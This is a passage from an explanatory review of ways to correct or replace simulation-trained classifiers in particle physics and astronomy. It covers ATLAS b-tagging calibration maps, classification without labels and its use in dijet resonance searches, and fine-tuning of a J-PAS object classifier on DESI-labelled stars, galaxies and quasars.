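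After the correction, simulated and real efficiencies agreed within the uncertainties for all four standard b-tagging cuts. They also agreed for three categories from a search for Higgs bosons decaying to charm quarks, which combine the tagger's outputs differently. With scale factors, ATLAS would have needed a separate calibration for each selection. But these checks used the same sample of jets as the map and cover only the efficiency for b-jets.

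The new method is about as precise as conventional scale factors. Its statistical uncertainty is smaller because the map is continuous, but it takes the mix of jet flavours from simulation. The conventional fit determines this mix from control regions, so it depends less on the simulation of top-quark pairs.

A map derived for one tagger's outputs does not apply to another's, so ATLAS would have to derive a new map for GN2, and again after a change to the simulation or the detector. The map also depends only on the jet's momentum and averages over its other properties, so it may be less accurate for b-jets in crowded events, which the requirement of exactly two jets excludes.

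### Classification without labels

Physicists can train an ordinary classifier without simulated events if they have two real samples with different proportions of signal and background. They train it to tell the two samples apart, then use it to separate signal from background. Metodiev and colleagues call this method classification without labels.

The proof that this works is short. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the signal fractions of the samples, with $f_1>f_2$, and let $r(x)$ be the density ratio of signal to background. The best classifier for telling the samples apart depends on their own density ratio,

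$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = \frac{f_1\,r(x) + 1-f_1}{f_2\,r(x)+1-f_2}.$$

The derivative of the sample ratio with respect to $r$ is $(f_1-f_2)/(f_2 r+1-f_2)^2$, which is always positive. The sample ratio therefore rises with $r$, and both classifiers rank all events in the same order. With fractions of 80% and 20%, the sample ratio is 2.1 for events with $r=4$ and 0.47 for events with $r=1/4$.

Physicists do not need to know the fractions for training, but they do need them to find the efficiencies $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_B$ of a cut. If 60% of the first sample and 30% of the second pass, then

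$$0.8\,\varepsilon_S + 0.2\,\varepsilon_B = 0.6,\qquad 0.2\,\varepsilon_S+0.8\,\varepsilon_B = 0.3,$$

which gives a signal efficiency of 70% and a background efficiency of 20%. The fractions often come from simulation, but simulation usually predicts the composition of a sample better than the details of single jets.

The proof requires signal events to look the same in both samples, and background events too. Otherwise the classifier also learns whatever else distinguishes the samples. The proof covers only two classes and assumes an ideal classifier trained on unlimited data. The closer the signal fractions of the two samples, the more events the classifier needs. Metodiev and colleagues tested the method on simulated quark and gluon jets, using five calculated quantities and 150,000 training events. With 80% quark jets in one sample and 20% in the other, it did about as well as training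 with correct labels. They had mixed both samples from the same simulated jets, which guaranteed that jets of each kind looked the same in both.

*Quark-versus-gluon tagging in CMS Open Data with CWoLa and TopicFlow* (Dolan, Gargalionis and Ore, 2023) tested the method on real collisions that CMS made public. Jets produced with a Z boson are mostly quark jets (74% in the simulation), while events with two or more jets and no Z boson contain more gluon jets (28% quark jets). About 42,000 real events passed the selection for the first sample and 82,000 for the second. In the second sample, some features of the simulated jets differed from those of the real jets by around 25%.

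Classifiers trained on labelled simulation did better than classifiers trained on these real mixtures when tested on simulated jets, but worse when tested on real jets. This reversal held for three estimates of the quark fractions. A test on simulated events can therefore lead physicists to choose the wrong classifier. But the test on real jets may favour the classifiers trained on the mixtures, because it relies on the same two kinds of samples. If quark jets next to a Z boson look different from other quark jets, a classifier that has learned this difference will seem better at recognising quarks than it is.

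Changing the simulation does not affect a classifier trained on real samples, although physicists may have to update the fractions and the efficiencies calculated from them. If the detector changes, they need new real samples and have to retrain the classifier.

### Searching for unknown particles

*Dijet resonance search with weak supervision* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) used classification without labels to look for new heavy particles that decay to two jets. The classifier learned to distinguish a sample of events in a window of the two jets' combined mass from a sample with neighbouring masses. A new particle would add signal mainly to the window. If there is no such particle, the samples have the same composition and the classifier can learn only random fluctuations. The analysis therefore used cross-validation to score events with a network that had not trained on them.

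The classifier used only the masses of the two individual jets, because any feature that changes with the combined mass would let the network separate the samples without a signal. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) solves this by correcting the comparison sample in two ways. One method, SALAD, learns weights that make simulated events match real ones at the neighbouring masses, then applies these weights to simulated events in the window. The other, CURTAINs, takes real events from the neighbouring masses and changes their features to those expected in the window. With these corrections, ATLAS could add two measures of each jet's internal structure to the classifier's inputs.

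The search covered collisions from 2015 to 2018 and found no significant excess. Both corrections assume the background changes smoothly with mass, so what a network learns on either side of the window also holds inside it. ATLAS has to repeat the procedure for each position of the window.

### Fine-tuning on labelled galaxies, stars and quasars

In astronomy, researchers can sometimes obtain correct labels for a small share of the real data. The J-PAS survey measures the brightness of objects through 54 narrow colour filters, which is faster than taking a full spectrum of each object but makes the objects harder to identify. López-Cano, Abramo and colleagues (2026), in *J-PAS*, trained a network to recognise stars, galaxies, and nearer and more distant quasars, which are bright galactic centres powered by black holes. The labels came from spectra that another survey, DESI, had taken of 52,020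 of the J-PAS objects.

The team used about 15,000 of these objects for training. They also made roughly 1.5 million artificial J-PAS measurements by calculating how DESI's spectra would look through the J-PAS filters and adding noise. They first trained the whole network on the artificial data. Then they froze its final part, which assigns the classes, and trained the earlier layers further on the real objects. Belle II's fine-tuning, by contrast, used new simulated events.

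The table shows results for 14,777 other real objects. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its true members that the network finds with the share of the network's selections that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the four classes.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1, distant quasars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial only | 0.917 | 0.729 | 0.37 |
| Real only | 0.950 | 0.792 | 0.55 |
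| Artificial, then real | 0.952 | 0.824 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning gave almost the same overall accuracy as training on the real labels alone. It helped mainly with quasars. Distant quasars make up less than 2% of the objects, so the real training set contained only a few hundred of them. Before fine-tuning, the network mistook 9.2% of real stars for distant quasars, compared with 1.2% of artificial stars. Fine-tuning reduced the rate for real stars to 0.9%, but the share of true distant quasars that the network found also fell by about 6%.

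López-Cano and colleagues used 15,000 labels for training and about as many again to choose the best network, so the method needed about 30,000 in total. Repeated trainings with different random seeds levelled off at the same performance, so the results do not seem to depend on the seed. The artificial data were unusually realistic because they came from real spectra. A simulation built from theory alone might be a worse starting point.

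López-Cano and colleagues suggest repeating the fine-tuning from time to time when observing conditions or the survey's calibration change slowly, which requires recent labelled objects but no new artificial data. The results are less certain to hold for the rest of the survey, because DESI chose which objects to observe, and both the artificial data and the real test objects reflect that choice. J-PAS also records objects that DESI would not have selected, and the test does not measure the network's accuracy on these.
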